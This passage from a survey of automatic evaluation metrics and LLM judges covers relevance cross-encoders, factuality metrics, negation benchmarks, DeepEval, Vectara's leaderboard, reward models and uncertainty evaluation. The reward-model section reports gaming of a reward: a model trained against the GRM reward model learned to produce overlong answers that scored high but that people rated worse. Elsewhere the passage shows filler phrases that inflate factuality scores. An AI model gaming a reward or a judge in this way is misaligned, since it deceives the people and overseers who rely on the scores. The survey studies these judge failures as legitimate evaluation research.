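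To find where the network does something similar, Lu and colleagues used path patching. It works on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. The components of interest are attention heads, which move information from some tokens to others. To test whether one head passes the effect of the extra word to a later component, the researchers run the network four times:

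1. They run the original input and store what every component outputs.
2. They do the same with the altered input.
3. They run the original input again but replace the first head's output with its output from the altered input. They hold everything else fixed except the later component, and record how that component changes.
4. They run the original input once more with the changed later component and measure how far the relevance score moves.

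If the score moves a lot, the information travels along that path. The researchers started from the final score and worked backwards, repeating the procedure for each head that mattered.

They found 13 matching heads in the early and middle layers. In these heads, words attend strongly to copies of themselves in the passage and more weakly to words with related meanings. As in BM25, the first occurrence of a query word matters most and repeats add little. Disabling the 13 heads lowered the average score of passages with an extra query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

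The model's matching is soft, so it counts synonyms and related words as well as exact copies. The same heads passed on the effects of exact repeats and related words. This lets the model recognise a paraphrase, but related words aren't always interchangeable. The paper's example of a related word is "Toronto", added to the sentence about Quebec. If a question is about one city, a model that works this way could give some credit to an answer that names another.

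The rarity signal is in the embedding matrix, the table that holds a starting vector for every word in the vocabulary. Lu and colleagues split this matrix into simpler components, each assigning one number to every word. The numbers in the largest component had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. To check that the network uses these numbers, the researchers edited the one for "computer". The score of the passage "computer computer computer" mostly rose when they made the word look rarer and mostly fell when they made it look more common.

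Four heads near the end of the network combine the two signals. One attends mainly to the rarest query words, two to words of medium or high rarity, and one to common words. They appear to add up the matches, weighting each by the word's rarity. Two other heads, just before them, spread information about the rarest words across the query.

To test this account, Lu and colleagues built a linear model from the same parts. With mᵢ for the total attention that query word i pays to the passage in the matching heads, wᵢ for its rarity signal, and aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ for fitted weights:

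score ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢ·mᵢ + bᵢ·wᵢ + cᵢ·mᵢ·wᵢ)

They pooled queries and passages from 12 datasets, grouped them by query length and fitted a separate linear model for each length. On passages not used in the fitting, the linear models' scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the network's real scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The comparison favours the linear models because their weights were fitted to the network's scores. But fitting weights to random inputs gave a correlation of about zero, so the fitting alone doesn't explain the result.

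A correlation of 0.84 means that the linear model accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores. The remaining variation matters for ranking. On NDCG@10, a measure of how well a system ranks the best passages first, the network averaged 0.51, the linear model 0.45 and the random inputs 0.35, so the linear model captures a little under two thirds of the network's advantage over random inputs. Lu and colleagues did not examine the network's other main type of layer, which may explain some of the gap.

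On this account, the network still differs from BM25, because attention in the matching heads depends on context, whereas BM25 counts strings. Padigela, Zamani and Croft (2019) had earlier found, in *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking*, that BERT relies less than BM25 on repeated query words. After they removed very common words, query words made up an average of 20% of the words in BM25's top ten passages for each query and 15% in BERT's. BERT's ranking was also much better.

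Lu and colleagues studied web passages, and nobody appears to have traced the mechanism on generated answers. If it works the same way on them, an answer that repeats the question's rare words and adds related terms will score well whether or not it is true. The results for the BGE rerankers suggest that other relevance models compute something different.

### Shallow features and factuality metrics

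Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six judges that check a text against its source. They trained a small network to predict human labels of factual consistency from surface features only: shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of sentence embeddings, the share of new words and sentences, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. The training and test data came from different datasets.

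On summaries of documents, this shallow model did about as well as SummaC, QuestEval and a trained metric called UniEval. On summaries of dialogue, it did better than all three. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4. When the researchers retrained it to predict the metrics' scores, its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with those scores, and most weakly for UniEval and GPT-4.

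This doesn't prove that the metrics use surface features. Supported summaries share more words with their sources, so two methods can agree because both detect support. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge this, and they also edited the summaries. Some edits were human corrections of factual errors, which should raise the score. Others, written by GPT-4, didn't change the facts and should have little effect on it.

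AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4 responded most to the corrections. SummaC responded little, and QuestEval did not respond on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary also raised most metrics' scores. This increase was larger than the one from correcting the error for SummaC and QuestEval, but smaller for MiniCheck and GPT-4.

Adding an empty phrase, either "the document discusses" or a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document, also raised the scores of most of the trained metrics, by 0.10 to 0.15. In one selected example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the claim was followed by "The document discusses."

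Part of this effect comes from averaging over sentences. MiniCheck gave 0.98 to the phrase by itself, and the average of 0.005 and 0.98 is 0.49. A copied source sentence can raise SummaC's average in the same way, however well the entailment model works. But averaging doesn't explain the whole effect. AlignScore gave 0.33 to one summary and 0.93 to a filler sentence, an average of 0.63, but it gave 0.76 to the two together.

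There seems to be no direct reply to Ramprasad and Wallace. In their revised version, they recommend using the shallow model to sort benchmark examples by difficulty, since even recent benchmarks contain errors that can be detected from surface features. Godbole and Jia's later results on reworded claims suggest the same bias, in their case against accurate paraphrases.

### How often overlap misleads

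Shared wording can be a useful cue even though it is imperfect. Zhang, Baldridge and He looked at about 1,000 pairs of real Quora questions that contain exactly the same words and found that 80% were paraphrases. *WANLI* cites two papers from 2022 that question whether cues of this kind in training data make models fragile in practice. Balamurali and Cheng added a word-match signal to their entailment judge, which made it slightly more accurate but also slightly more likely to accept wrong answers.

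In Deng's two simulations of a question-answering help page, the more accurate method depended on the material. In the first, users rephrased real Quora questions, and cosine similarity ranked the right entry first 86% of the time. A classifier trained on PAWS pairs, which processed both texts with a seven-billion-parameter language model, did so only 43% of the time on its own. In the second, some entries had the same words as another entry in a different order. For questions about those entries, cosine similarity was right 47% of the time and the classifier 83%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 90%.

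In grading, too, the share of wrong answers a judge passes depends on how many of them reuse the reference's words. Suppose a judge passes 5% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of those that reuse the reference's words, which is about the rate at which BERT-base fails on HANS. If 2% of the wrong answers are of that kind, the judge passes 6.7% of all wrong answers. If 30% are, the same judge passes 30.5%.

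For questions about names and dates, the low figure is probably closer, since a wrong answer usually names someone or something else. On NQ-open, most answers shared no words with the reference. The risk is greater for questions about direction, comparison or conditions, such as which company sued which, which of two drugs is stronger, or when to stop treatment. For example, the answer "Stop taking the drug" repeats part of the reference "If a rash appears, stop taking the drug" but omits the condition, which is the constituent shortcut in HANS. A developer can estimate the risk by sampling passed answers that overlap heavily with the reference and having people count how many are wrong.

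## Controlled tests of negation, contradiction and altered facts

Similarity models tend to give high scores to opposite instructions such as "administer the study drug" and "withhold the study drug", which differ by only one word. This happens because people rated many contradictory sentences as fairly similar in the models' training data. Researchers measure how often automatic judges miss a change in meaning by making a small edit that reverses or falsifies a text and checking whether the score falls.

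### Pairs of passages that differ by a negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested search models on 2,556 pairs of passages that differ mainly by a negation. One pair is about stainless steel replacing nickel in coins. According to one passage, this happened everywhere except the United States and Canada, and according to the other, it happened there too.

For each passage, crowd workers wrote one query that the other passage must not answer. For the nickel pair, suitable queries might be "Which metal replaced nickel in coins around the world but not in the United States?" and "Which metal replaced nickel in coins everywhere, including the United States?" The workers could not use any word that occurs in only one of the two passages, so matching words gives a model little help.

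A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so guessing scores 25% (½ × ½). A model that ignores the negation usually ranks the same passage first both times, so it gets one query right and one wrong and gets no credit. A score far below 25% therefore suggests that the model ignores negation, not that it reverses it.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. The table arranges some of their results by what each model learned to do.

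| Model | Type | Training objective | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older models | Bi-encoder | Mostly relevance | 6.5–11.1% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | Embedding and text generation | 39.0% |
| stsb-roberta-large | Cross-encoder | Similarity | 24.9% |
| nli-deberta-v3-base | Cross-encoder | Entailment | 30.2% |
| qnli-electra-base | Cross-encoder | Whether a sentence answers a question | 34.1% |
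| monoT5 small | Cross-encoder | Relevance | 27.7% |
| monoT5 base | Cross-encoder | Relevance | 34.9% |
| monoT5 3B | Cross-encoder | Relevance | 50.6% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | Relevance | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | Relevance | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | LLM that sees both passages | General | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | LLM that sees both passages | General, with reasoning | 77.3% |

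This test uses the entailment model outside the task it was trained for, which is comparing statements. A question is neither true nor false, so no passage can entail it. The model's 30.2% result is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a contradiction between an answer and a reference.

Among the relevance models, larger monoT5 models do better than smaller ones, but training data probably matters more than size. The Jina model has 278 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest monoT5, and still does much better. Its training data aren't public, but van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that they contain more or better examples of negation. Three BGE rerankers scored only 32% to 44%, although models from the same family did well on Deng's reordered sentences, so a model that is sensitive to word order evidently isn't always sensitive to negation.

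Weller and colleagues put human performance at 100%, but only three people took the test, on ten pairs each. Later checks suggest that some of the pairs are unclear. The classifier in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found no negation in 31 of the 225 validation pairs. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a human review of 76 queries ended in a tie for 19 and no decision for four. They compared 52 clear preferences with the official labels, and five disagreed. Some of the gap between o3-mini and a perfect score may therefore come from the test itself.

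### Training models to handle negation

Fine-tuning on NevIR's training pairs raised monoT5 base's NevIR score from 34.9% to 71.3% but made the model worse at ordinary ranking. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested ordinary ranking on MS MARCO using mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. The fine-tuned model scored only 0.16. They then chose a different checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) based on its average result across both tests, and it scored 0.30 on MS MARCO and 71.6% on NevIR.

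A bi-encoder gained about as much from fine-tuning, rising from 11.1% to 50.1% of pairs correct, but still scored well below monoT5 base. The checkpoint that did best on NevIR scored only 0.06 on MS MARCO, while the compromise version scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. In one example, the fine-tuned model no longer matched a name exactly and favoured pages about other famous people. That side effect would be a problem in a grader, since many wrong answers name the wrong person.

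High scores after fine-tuning could also mean that a model has learned the style of NevIR rather than negation in general. To check, van den Elsen and colleagues used a second dataset, *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,452 queries that exclude something, such as a request for science-fiction films from 2019 besides *Avengers: Endgame*. Each query comes with one passage that fits and one about the excluded item, so guessing scores 50%. Search models trained on two standard datasets scored between 51% and 68%.

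Only monoT5 base improved on one dataset after training on the other. The bi-encoder, a seven-billion-parameter language model and ColBERT improved only on the kind of query they had trained on. ColBERT matches each token of the query to its most similar token in the passage, much as BERTScore does. For a query that excluded the band the Decemberists, the band's name produced a strong match in the passage that ColBERT should have rejected, while the word "excluding" matched almost nothing. In grading, an answer that names what the question ruled out could receive a high relevance score for the same reason.

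A method in *NSFL* (2026) needs no retraining. It scores each passage against both the negated query and its positive version, then exaggerates the difference:

new score = 2 · S(negated query, passage) − S(positive query, passage)

Suppose a bi-encoder gives passages A and B scores of 0.80 and 0.78 for the positive query, and 0.790 and 0.785 for the negated one. A still ranks first for the negated query, when B should. The method changes the scores for the negated query to 0.78 for A and 0.79 for B, which puts B first. It raised the share of correct NevIR pairs by 19 to 25 percentage points. But NevIR includes the positive version of each query, and a grader would have to write one for every negated question.

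### Marking one text at a time

In NevIR, a model has to choose between two passages, whereas a judge usually has to mark a single answer. Bian and colleagues placed the NevIR passages in realistic lists of search results. They then had Qwen3-14B, an open language model, grade each of the top 20 passages on its own, from 0 to 4, with 4 for a passage that explicitly meets every condition in the query.

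For 21% of the queries, both NevIR passages got the top grade of 4. If the official labels are right, one of the two grades was wrong in each of these pairs. For another 6% of queries, the passages tied at a lower grade. When the grades differed, the right passage got the higher one 92% of the time.

Bian and colleagues broke ties with the original search scores, which were right about half the time. With tie-breaking, Qwen got 59.0% of pairs right, compared with 43.4% for a BGE cross-encoder. In a separate run without tie-breaking, BGE ranked the passages correctly for 70.0% of single queries and Qwen for 64.8%. The cross-encoder's finer scale helps with ranking but doesn't settle where to set a pass mark.

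A ranker can also order a pair correctly but place the right passage far down a longer list. A ranker that Bian and colleagues trained only on NevIR pairs ranked the right passage above the other for 56.6% of queries, up from 52.3% for the original search scores. However, it placed the right passage 92nd on average, compared with fourth for the original scores. This would matter for a score such as NRP, which depends on an answer's rank among many web pages.

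Reversing a single claim in a long document barely changes the document's embedding. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 documents. When the search results included both the original and the edited version, two recent embedding models scored the original higher 56% and 52% of the time, and the median difference in score was 0.01. The queries were broad topics that didn't favour either claim, so the lack of preference isn't an error in itself. BM25 scored the original higher for 84% of the smallest edits, but it doesn't model negation, so the difference must have come from changes in the words or the length.

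### Altered names, numbers and dates

Zhang and colleagues noticed in 2019 that BERTScore, the metric they developed, could miss a changed fact. It gave high scores to a translation with "Tuesday" where the reference has "Monday", and to another with "English" in place of "German language".

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested more systematically whether a correct translation scored higher than a bad one, with a second correct translation as the reference. On their first dataset, BERTScore scored the correct translation higher in 75.5% of examples and BLEU in 36.2%. BERTScore did worst on punctuation and on function words such as prepositions, where it was right less than half the time.

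On a second dataset, the wording of the bad translation affected BERTScore's accuracy more than the type of error did. In the easy version of the test, BERTScore was right on at least 97% of examples of each error type. When the bad translation was worded much like the reference, its accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every error type except untranslated words, where it was 73%.

Each test in Chen and Eger's MENLI uses that difficult case, with a reference, a paraphrase in different words, and a copy of the reference with one kind of error. For a reference stating that trade exceeded "$100 billion", the paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars" and the faulty copy has "$814 billion". A metric passes if it scores the paraphrase higher than the faulty copy, so random guessing would pass about 50% of the tests.

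Nine kinds of edit change the meaning: adding a noun, dropping words, adding or removing a negation, and replacing a noun, verb, adjective, number, pronoun or name. Three others only make the text less fluent. The entailment metric for translations averages the entailment scores in both directions. It should be close to 1 for a correct paraphrase and close to 0 for a sentence with the wrong number.

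| Metric | Meaning-changing edits, accuracy | Human ratings of single translations, Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.2% | 0.38 |
| ROUGE | 28.7% | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 0.71 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 92.1% | 0.45 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 92.3% | 0.44 |

The entailment metrics catch these errors far better than the other metrics do, but they predict human ratings of ordinary translations much worse than BERTScore and BLEURT do. One likely reason is that raters also penalise clumsy writing, whereas the entailment metrics were mostly at chance on edits that affected only fluency. The other metrics were weakest on names, numbers and pronouns and did well on added or missing words.

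Because the two kinds of metric make different mistakes, Chen and Eger combined them. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average, with N for the entailment metric, M for the other metric and w for the weight:

C = w·N + (1 − w)·M

With the weight w set to 0.2, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rose by about 4%, to roughly 0.64. Its accuracy on all twelve kinds of edit rose by about 24%, from 65% to roughly 81%. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8.

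Token F1 has the same weakness as BLEU and ROUGE, and the weakness is greater in long texts. *MemWM* (2026) tested token F1 on descriptions of simulated environments such as an online shop. The score still averaged 0.93 after the researchers swapped objects and places or changed prices and numbers.

### Varying wording and meaning separately

Tests of this kind can make a metric look worse than it is. A negation changes one or two words of a sentence, while a natural paraphrase changes most of the words. If a test compares only close negations with distant paraphrases, a metric that depends even slightly more on wording than on meaning will score almost all the negations above the paraphrases.

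Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by writing four versions of each instruction. An invented example for "Withhold the drug from patients with a rash" would be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the drug from any patient with a rash | People whose skin breaks out must not receive it |
| Opposite meaning | Administer the drug to patients with a rash | Anyone whose skin breaks out should be given it |

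Frias tested nine embedding configurations on two tasks. When reversals had similar wording and paraphrases had different wording, the ROC AUC was exactly zero in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. When the wording was equally close for both, AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling close reversals from close paraphrases. Embeddings carry some information about negation, but the best cosine cutoffs for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

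Frias also audited a filter in working software that was supposed to flag any rewrite that changed an instruction. The filter accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 harmful edits. It flagged only rewrites with a cosine below 0.60, and every harmful edit scored above 0.83. Scores separated good rewrites from bad ones worst when the edit changed a quantity or turned "must" into "should", and were nearer to chance for negation.

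Replacing the cosine with an entailment model gave an AUC of 0.83 on one set of edits but only 0.53 on a second, separately written set. That is much weaker than the results in MENLI. The second set has only 40 examples, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. Some of the edits also don't contradict the original. "Patients must fast" arguably entails "patients should fast", so an entailment model with the original as its premise could correctly accept the weaker instruction. Checking entailment in both directions should catch the change.

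### Partly correct answers

A useful score should fall as a long answer accumulates factual errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from Natural Questions with reference answers a few sentences long. A language model paraphrased each reference and then produced four versions with more and more dates, names and other details altered. The researchers correlated each judge's scores with the level of alteration, so the ideal correlation is −1.

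| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness, GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits claims, entailment model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Gemma-3 12B splits claims, entailment model checks them | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B as judge | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The first three methods score an answer by how many of its claims pass. The entailment model is a version of DeBERTa. Llama 3.3 70B did better when it split answers into claims for the entailment model than when it graded whole answers itself. The study included no stronger LLM judge.

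The design also favours methods that count facts. One question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged answers have the wrong date and other errors but still name Britain, and only the fourth changes Britain to Spain. A count of correct facts falls steadily across the four. A judge that scored only whether the answer named the right country would give the first three full marks and fail the fourth, which would lower its correlation even though its verdicts were reasonable.

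### Edits that should not change the score

A judge also has to ignore harmless changes. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should leave them equally well supported by the source. The edits included paraphrases, simpler sentences, synonyms and logically equivalent negations, such as "not unsafe" for "safe".

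All six metrics in the study reacted to some of the edits. AlignScore's ratings of legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing, shortening or equivalent negation, which rewords a statement using a negation but keeps its meaning. The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores changed little overall, but equivalent negation affected them, especially in legal texts. UniEval had trouble with equivalent negation in all three fields. Judges can therefore be too sensitive to the word "not", as well as not sensitive enough.

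Mujahid and colleagues suggest that legal language is unusually difficult for the metrics. Another possible reason is that legal summaries started with the highest scores on every metric and so had the most room to fall. MiniCheck gave the original legal summaries an average of 0.47 to 0.60, depending on how much source text it was given, and the story summaries 0.11 to 0.19. Experts had written the story summaries, and MiniCheck still scored them low, so its stability there is weak evidence that it judges them well.

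GPT-4o made all the edits, and the researchers used an entailment model, with no human review, to check that the edits preserved the meaning. This check is weak because the study tests whether such models can recognise equivalent sentences.

### From edited texts to real errors

Tests with edited texts can reveal a weakness in a judge, but the judge's error rate also depends on how often real answers trigger that weakness. Chen and Eger's results let us compare edited and natural errors directly. They checked summaries against source documents, first with their own meaning-changing edits and then with Rank19, a set of correct and incorrect summaries whose errors occurred naturally. BARTScore and SUPERT are older metrics that can work without a reference. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each metric preferred the correct text.

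| Metric | Artificial edits | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| SUPERT | 27% | 67% |
| BARTScore | 39% | 80% |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 63% | 89% |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 72% | 87% |

Every metric did much better on real errors than on artificial edits. The entailment metrics beat the older ones on both, but their lead was much larger on artificial edits. The RoBERTa metric led BARTScore by 33 points on artificial edits and by 7 on real errors. The order of the two entailment metrics also changed, although the gap between them on real errors is small.

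Chen and Eger also discuss a separate translation test in which BERTScore and similar metrics mostly scored above 95%. That test compared an ordinary translation with a damaged copy of it, so, unlike in MENLI, the correct text had no disadvantage in shared words. Whether BERTScore scores 61% or 95% can thus depend on which correct text the researchers pair with the wrong one.

Real answers probably fall between these extremes. A model that answers from memory doesn't start from the reference, so its wrong answers will often differ from it in many words. A model that summarises a document tends to reuse the document's sentences, so an error may be a single wrong number or a missing "not". Near-misses are also likely when the reference is a number or a date. None of these studies measured how often near-misses occur among current models' wrong answers.

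## What happens when the scores are put to use

Developers and researchers use automatic scores to test software, rank and train models, and compare research methods. In each case, the judge's errors can carry over into the result.

### DeepEval's change of judge

DeepEval, an open-source toolkit from the company Confident AI, tests the output of language-model applications. According to DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics*, the toolkit runs more than 20 million evaluations a day. Its answer relevancy metric scores how well an answer addresses the question.

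An early version of DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* documentation page describes a metric that used models trained on MS MARCO. The default was a cross-encoder, with a bi-encoder as an alternative, and the example code set the minimum passing score at 0.5. The page justifies the default by claiming that bi-encoders give higher scores to answers of about the same length as the question, whether or not they are relevant. It then describes the score as the cosine similarity between two vectors, which applies only to the bi-encoder.

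Later versions of DeepEval use a language model to score relevancy. An intermediate version used GPT-4, and the current page, also called *Answer Relevancy*, lists GPT-5.4 as the default. The model splits the answer into statements and judges whether each is relevant to the question. The score is the fraction of statements judged relevant, so an answer with three relevant statements and a polite opening gets 0.75.

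The new judge still measures only relevance, so a false answer can score as high as a true one. The current page warns users of this and recommends checking answers separately against the retrieved documents.

The documentation does not explain why DeepEval dropped the cross-encoder. In *LLM Evaluation Metrics*, Confident AI's co-founder Jeffrey Ip gives general reasons for preferring LLM judges: entailment models can struggle with long texts, and BLEURT is limited by its training data. Ip supports this with results in which a GPT-4 judge matches human ratings of summaries better than ROUGE, BERTScore and other metrics do. Those results don't include a relevance cross-encoder, so they are only indirect evidence about the dropped metric.

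Cheaper classifiers have since become an option again. In DeepEval's hybrid mode, a language model extracts the statements. Jev, the decision model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on claims from LLM-AggreFact, then estimates the probability that each statement is relevant. Statements above 0.65 count as relevant, those below 0.35 as irrelevant, and the rest as borderline. In a third mode, Jev scores the whole answer without a language model.

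### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims. Each model summarises a set of articles, and a small classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1 against its article. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and publishes the percentage of such summaries for each model, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

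By late 2025, the best models had very similar scores, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new set includes technical manuals and articles on law and medicine, and some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. Hallucination rates rose on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a software company's guide, lists HHEM-2.3 as the current judge and says the leaderboard was last updated in May 2026.

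For a model with a measured rate of 10%, the larger set cuts the 95% sampling error from about 1.9 points to 0.7. It does nothing about HHEM's own mistakes. If t is the true share of faulty summaries, s the share of those that HHEM catches and f the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = t·s + (1 − t)·f

When hallucinations are rare, good summaries that are wrongly flagged can make up most of the measured hallucination rate. Suppose HHEM catches 70% of faulty summaries from two models. Model A copies the article's wording, so HHEM wrongly flags only 2% of its good summaries. Model B rewords more, and HHEM wrongly flags 8%. If the true hallucination rates are 6% for A and 4% for B, the measured rates are 6.1% and 10.5%, so B ranks below A even though it hallucinates less. These error rates are invented, but Godbole and Jia found that automatic judges reject many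 supported claims that share little wording with the source.

The same problem affects Vectara's finding that models hallucinate more on longer articles. The models may well do so, but entailment judges also make more mistakes on long sources. Telling the two effects apart would require human labels for both short and long articles.

Most public evidence on HHEM's accuracy concerns an older, open version. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% on FaithBench's deliberately hard cases, barely better than guessing. The commercial model may do better. Still, specialised detectors have no clear general lead over LLM judges. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen et al., 2026) compared detectors on answers based on retrieved documents and found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with them.

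### A small encoder as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may have to score several answers to every prompt, so a small encoder is attractive. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built one called PrefBERT for questions with no single right answer.

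PrefBERT is a cross-encoder with 150 million parameters. It takes a reference answer and a candidate answer together as input, but not the question. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 examples with quality ratings s from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to (s − 1) ÷ 4 and minimised the squared error.

They used PrefBERT to train two small Qwen2.5 models with an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers. With rᵢ for the reward of answer i, r̄ for the group's average and σ for its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is:

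Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 give the same advantages. A metric with a compressed scale, such as BERTScore, therefore produces as strong a training signal as one with a wide scale, even if the small differences between its scores are mostly noise.

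For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained models with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM, a three-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers without a reference. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 rated answers to the full test set, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Answers rated 4 or 5 count as good.

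| Reward | Good answers, GPT-4 | Good answers, people | Mean human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.2% | 37.8% | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 71.6% | 31.7% | 2.55 | 710 |

People rated the model trained with PrefBERT highest. GPT-4 rated the models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore below the model with no further training, but people rated them slightly above it.

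The human results should be read with caution. PrefBERT's overall mean of 3.36 is lower than its mean on each of the three datasets (3.50 to 3.60), which is impossible if the overall figure averages the same ratings. Its overall share of good answers is inconsistent in the same way. A simple average over the datasets gives a mean rating of 3.55 and 57% good answers, so PrefBERT still leads the other rewards. However, when the researchers ranked the answers directly, PrefBERT's overall win rate was 17.4%, almost the same as ROUGE-L's 17.1%.

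A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as happened with GRM. GRM gave higher rewards to longer answers, and by step 60 the model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. People found these answers wordy and rated them below the untrained model's, a difference that GPT-4's ratings did not show. GPT-4 also tends to favour length, and it rated the answers about as highly as those from the model trained with PrefBERT.

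Training on a judge's scores can make a rare judging error common. Suppose a judge gives an undeserved top score to 5% of answers. With four answers per prompt, about 19% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁴) will have at least one such answer. Training then favours whatever those answers have in common, so the share of undeserved top scores grows. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can therefore become inaccurate on answers from a model trained on its scores.

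PrefBERT may have such a bias too. After training, 81% of the model's answers used formatting such as headings and lists, up from 29%. The raters often found these answers easier to read, so the change could be a real improvement. But the study doesn't test whether PrefBERT rewards formatting for its own sake, and it has no separate measure of factual accuracy. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison with independent raters or newer models.

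### When judge errors distort research

Researchers also use automatic judges to evaluate uncertainty scores, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. An automatic judge normally decides which answers are right. The usual measure is ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing an uncertainty score against a judge's scores is unreliable if both depend on the same irrelevant feature, such as length. One common uncertainty score is the negative of the probability the model gave its whole answer. That probability is a product with one factor per token, each normally below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. The F1 version of ROUGE-L gives longer answers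 lower scores.

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are correct. An uncertainty score that measures only length then has a true AUC of 0.50. The judge grades every answer correctly except for 30 of the 50 correct long answers, which it marks wrong.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks right | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Judge marks wrong | 50 | 80 | 130 |

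There are 70 × 130, or 9,100, ways to pair an answer marked right with one marked wrong. In 4,000 pairs (50 × 80), the answer marked right is the short one, so the length score orders them "correctly". In another 4,100 pairs, both answers have the same length, and each tie counts as half. The measured AUC is:

(4,000 + 0.5 × 4,100) ÷ 9,100 = 0.66

A worthless score now looks useful, even though 85% of the judge's verdicts are right. If the judge's 30 mistakes were split equally between short and long answers, the measured AUC would stay at 0.50.

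Errors unrelated to the uncertainty score are less harmful. Let p be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

As long as p + q is more than 1, every AUC moves towards 0.5 but the scores' ranking by AUC stays the same, apart from sampling error. In the example, p is 1 and q is 100/130, or 0.77. An uncertainty score with a true AUC of 0.70 and no connection to length would have a measured AUC of 0.65, which is below the 0.66 of the worthless length score.

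Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven judges, using answers from four models on four question sets. Answer length, measured in tokens or characters, performed competitively with real uncertainty methods when the judge used word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last with an LLM judge or AlignScore. Those two judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers that each had four human labels.

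Santilli and colleagues group AlignScore with the LLM judges and recommend the whole category. Their results support using judges whose scores don't depend on length, at least on questions with one short correct answer. The results don't show that large models are better judges than small ones, because AlignScore is a small encoder.

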